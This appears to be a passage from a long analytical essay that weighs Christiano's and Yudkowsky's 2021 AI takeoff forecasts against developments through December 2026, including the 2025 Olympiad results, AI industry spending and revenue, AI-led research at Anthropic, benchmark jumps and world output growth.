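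In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) described these results as unofficial gold medals. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both models scored 35 out of 42 and failed only on problem 6. The minimum score for gold was 35.

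A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Manifold lists the date as 9 December. The market's rules required Yudkowsky or Christiano to acknowledge the result before it could resolve. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, resolved to no on 29 July, so Yudkowsky would have lost under the Grand Challenge's open-source rule. He would also have lost under the deadline in Alexander's post, which described the bet as being about an AI winning "before 2025", because no AI had won gold in the three earlier contests.

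Yudkowsky therefore earned his bit, and Christiano was right about the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), from a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the medals showed little about new abilities. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team:

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | Solved by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
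| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. This one had a single hard problem, and only two others since 2000 had been as hard. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 on the American olympiad that spring, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five solved problems were easier than either, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had managed. Epoch AI considered reliability the real advance. Each system could submit only one answer per problem, in ordinary mathematical prose that no program can check, and each produced five proofs without a gap.

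This is convincing about the months before July 2025, but the bet was about forecasts from 2022, and by that standard the change was very large. In 2021 Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's effort, had predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. Christiano had expected that a gold, if it came, would probably go to a more traditional theorem prover in a lucky year. The 2025 problems were lucky in much the way the former juror had described, since a system could score 35 points without solving the sixth problem, but the winning systems were general language models, and OpenAI said it had not built its model for the olympiad.

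The result is better evidence about the speed of progress than about whether it was gradual or sudden. Before the contest, Christiano said on Manifold that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. But AI went from just below gold in 2024 to just reaching it in 2025, which looks more like fast but gradual progress than a sudden jump. Yudkowsky had given the event a higher probability, but that does not mean it happened the way his theory of takeoff would suggest.

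Alexander had advised readers to update "a little" towards Yudkowsky if AI won. His post cited a Metaculus estimate of 69% for a slow takeoff. Applying Christiano's planned shift on hard takeoff in full would lower that to about 49%, which is more than a little. But Christiano had promised a smaller shift if the hardest problem remained unsolved, and his own doubts about the bet are a reason to make it smaller still, so Alexander's advice, though vague, was probably about right.

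### Alexander's later writing on takeoff

Alexander returned to the subject in June 2023 with "Davidson On Takeoff Speeds", about a model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it, and that AI well beyond human level would follow within a year. Alexander accepted that he and others had been misleading in calling this kind of takeoff "slow". He compared the takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but still deadly.

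The correction affects how to read Alexander's 2022 verdict. If AI does a fifth of all work at no cost and people do the rest at their old speed, output rises by a quarter. If AI does half, output doubles. On Davidson's timetable, AI could go from a fifth to half in a year or two, so output might begin doubling every year before it had completed a four-year doubling. A forecast can therefore follow Christiano's reasoning closely and still nearly fail his criterion.

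Alexander went further in this direction in April 2025 as a co-author of "AI 2027", a scenario led by the forecaster and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI makes a leading laboratory's research 50% faster in early 2026 and about fifty times faster by September 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The mechanism is the gradual one Alexander defended on Christiano's behalf in 2022, but the whole process takes about two years, too short for a four-year doubling of world output.

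Alexander told his readers that he expected the decisive events to come somewhat later than in the scenario and automation to proceed more slowly, and he suggested treating the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Still, he had used "slow" and "gradual" almost interchangeably in 2022, and by 2025 he was taking seriously a takeoff that was gradual in its mechanism but fast by Christiano's definition.

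## The two positions against events up to December 2026

### Spending and revenue

Apart from the Olympiad bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky made several remarks in September 2021 that people can now compare with figures. In the boldest, from Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano described the run-up to a takeoff as a time when Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research and the world would invest something like trillions in AI, with revenues "probably in the trillions" too. He put spending on AI research in 2021 at about $10 billion a year. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment could grow that fast only if AI made huge profits somewhere that regulators couldn't block.

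Christiano gave no date, so he isn't wrong merely because 2026 falls short of his picture. Investment in 2026 comes close to it. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) put the year's planned capital spending at up to $205 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and about $740 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. But the data centres and equipment they are buying also run search engines, advertising and other companies' software, and only an unknown part of the spending goes towards automating research. Christiano had also said that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. The planned rise of about 80% from 2025 to 2026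 is steep, but far smaller than that.

Revenue is much further behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Financial Times figures quoted in August put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and over $40 billion for OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). Together that is about a twentieth of $2 trillion.

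The gap could close quickly. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth then slowed to 45% over the third quarter. Even that pace, equivalent to 4.4 times a year, would turn $105 billion into $2 trillion in about two years if the whole industry could sustain it. Yudkowsky's "prohibited" outcome has not happened, but it no longer looks far-fetched.

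### Coding tools and Nvidia

Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would bet on lightly regulated products, such as Codex and romantic chatbots.

Christiano guessed that Codex's annual revenue would quickly reach some figure below $10 million and then double every year. Five doublings from $10 million in 2021 give an upper limit of $320 million for 2026. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put the annualised revenue of its coding assistant, Claude Code, at over $2.5 billion, nearly eight times that limit.

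Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took "a massive leap in 2 years" and programmers everywhere adopted it. His view allowed for both outcomes, so it earns little credit for either. But Christiano would have lost both versions of the bet they discussed. In the version Yudkowsky suggested, Christiano would back his own growth path and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else". Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some figure, because big jumps in value would surprise him.

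He was wrong mainly about speed. Revenue that goes from $10 million to $2.5 billion in four and a half years multiplies by about 3.4 each year, and that growth could follow a smooth curve. Claude Code's revenue went from zero to billions of dollars within about a year of its release, which looks more like a jump, but several companies were already selling similar tools when it launched.

Christiano's forecast about Nvidia, whose chips train most AI systems, did worse. He thought Nvidia sold its chips for ten times their cost and expected competitors to erode the markup, so he predicted that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chipmaker TSMC. The same idea had already cost him some profit over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. By the end of October 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen about ninefold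 since the conversation and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 65% in the financial year ending in January 2022 to 75% three years later.

This matters a little for takeoff, because Christiano's theory relies on competitors crowding into any valuable field until nobody is far ahead. Yudkowsky had called Nvidia's markup "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs" for that reason. Nvidia stayed far ahead for years while the rewards for catching up grew enormously.

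### AI doing AI research

Anthropic has published more than its rivals about how much AI research is now done by AI. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Claude now writes 90% of its own code, citing the company's October filing for a stock market listing. Infobae reported from the same filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

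Research has not sped up 45 times. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, considered the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and each result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else, then instant coding would only double the number of results and the amount of code. A 45-fold rise in code therefore suggests that engineers now write much code that once wouldn't have been worth the effort. One commenter on Kwa's post said that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before.

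Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is closer to what Yudkowsky and Christiano debated. Anthropic published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Over 90% involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

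The obvious weakness is that the grader was also Claude. The rise may also look more abrupt than the underlying change, because a task counts only once Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it. Another Anthropic experiment, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, tested Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, a much gentler rise.

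Outsiders have checked the overall effect once, when a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the team tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. Estimates varied widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

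The result surprised some specialists. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic itself had said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

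Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement has held up well. His milestone in 2021 was an AI that makes humans and AI together twice as good at advancing AI, across the whole field and with all the usual bottlenecks. One company may now have roughly reached it. Yudkowsky had guessed that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour. It has lasted ten months if counted from February 2026, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research, and more than five years if counted from Codex.

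Yudkowsky could answer that none of this is self-improvement in his sense, because humans still choose the goals and check the work. He had asked in the log whether Christiano would count a narrow algorithm that helps design chips and so halves the time needed to write a paper. If none of this counts, the mediocre stage hasn't begun, and nobody knows how long it will last. But he had also said it wouldn't surprise him if the decisive system were a "weird powerful prototype" that nobody had used to automate much AI research, because earlier versions weren't useful for it or big companies hadn't adopted them. Companies have eagerly adopted AI for this work. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan.

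How much longer the interval will last depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If research now runs at twice its old pace and stays there, the next 12 months will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again over the year, they will bring about 2.9 years' worth. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, as Christiano once imagined, the year will bring far more.

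Cotra (2026), who took part in the 2021 conversations and now works at METR, drew a fast-takeoff conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that time, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has itself described a bottleneck, as its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Christiano guessed in 2021 that, around the point where AI starts to contribute more than humans, AI's impact would take about a year to double, "rather than weeks".

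### Smooth or sudden

Broad measures of AI capability have risen steeply without a break. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete alone, measured by how long they take a person. The Next Web reported that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which means its yearly growth has risen from a little over threefold to about eightfold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so the newest figures deserve less trust than the older ones.

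Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mowshowitz noted that anyone looking only at the scores of Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. Including the scores of unreleased models shows a general acceleration instead. That fits Christiano's remark that release decisions would determine the size of each step.

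Progress on single tests has been far more abrupt. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. Humans could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests hacking on simulated company networks, saw a similar jump. In April a model beat its small, weakly defended network for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. The networks had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

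Steady improvement can look sudden on tests like these. If breaking into a network takes 50 steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in 200. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. The error rate may have fallen tenfold with each new model, but the institute would see failure, then frequent success, then almost certain success.

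This explanation favours Christiano on how the technology develops and Yudkowsky on how much warning people get. People who saw the March scores had no good way to predict that the November scores would be so high, and Gwern found the same problem with the Penn Treebank trend. The owner of a network also cares mainly about whether a hacker succeeds, regardless of the trend in AI capabilities behind it.

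Progress in mathematics is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. In 2021 he objected that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply AI would move quickly from much worse than humans to much better. Christiano thought it would probably "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". AI fell just short of Olympiad gold in July 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In little more than two years, AI had gone from a gifted teenager's level to settling questions that specialists had been unable to settle for decades. That is much slower than a foom lasting hours, but faster than what most people in 2021 would have called slow.

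Christiano did best on the question of where progress would come from. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, might be a counterexample to Christiano's view. Gwern estimated that its predecessor would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano replied that hardly anybody worked on this benchmark. He added that it had probably seen a fourfold gain one year and a twofold gain the next, so another fourfold gain was not astonishing. He agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from a mainstream field with far more investment than language models had in 2021, and said that "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded" would seriously challenge it.

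Five years later, the most capable systems are general models descended from those language models, built by some of the best-funded companies in the world. No system from a neglected area of research has overtaken them. Yudkowsky had said that AGI could come from an approach that few people had worked on since an earlier prototype. That may still prove true of a future system, but it does not describe the systems built so far well.

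### World output and the spread of opinion

None of this is visible in world output, the measure Christiano chose. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.3% for the year, a rate that would double output in about 21 years. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected ordinary growth at this stage, so the growth figures favour neither position.

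The criterion remains undecided because output has not yet doubled over either four years or one year. Time could become a problem for Christiano, because even a boom that began in January 2027 would need about three years to complete a four-year doubling, and output would have to avoid doubling in a single year before then. For example, if output grew by 3% in 2026, 10% in 2027, 25% in 2028 and 45% in 2029, it would just double over those four years, and he would win at the end of 2029. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, he could still win, but only if the time needed to build factories and power stations limited economic growth afterwards.

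Forecasters have drifted further towards Yudkowsky since Alexander's post. The Metaculus forecast of a slow takeoff fell from 69% in April 2022 to 57% in April 2025 and was unchanged that October. The companion question, on an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, stood at 61%, with only 45 forecasters. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether this would happen before 2050, and forecasters gave it 43%. A one-year doubling would normally satisfy that question too, so they thought it more likely than not that neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling would occur by 2050. All these forecasts predate the events of 2026.

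Expert opinion in late 2026 varies widely. Mowshowitz thought that research at Anthropic was accelerating several months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027", the scenario Alexander helped to write. He also quoted an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. There is ample time for a four-year doubling of world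 output before Erdil's median date, but almost none under Cotra's extrapolation.
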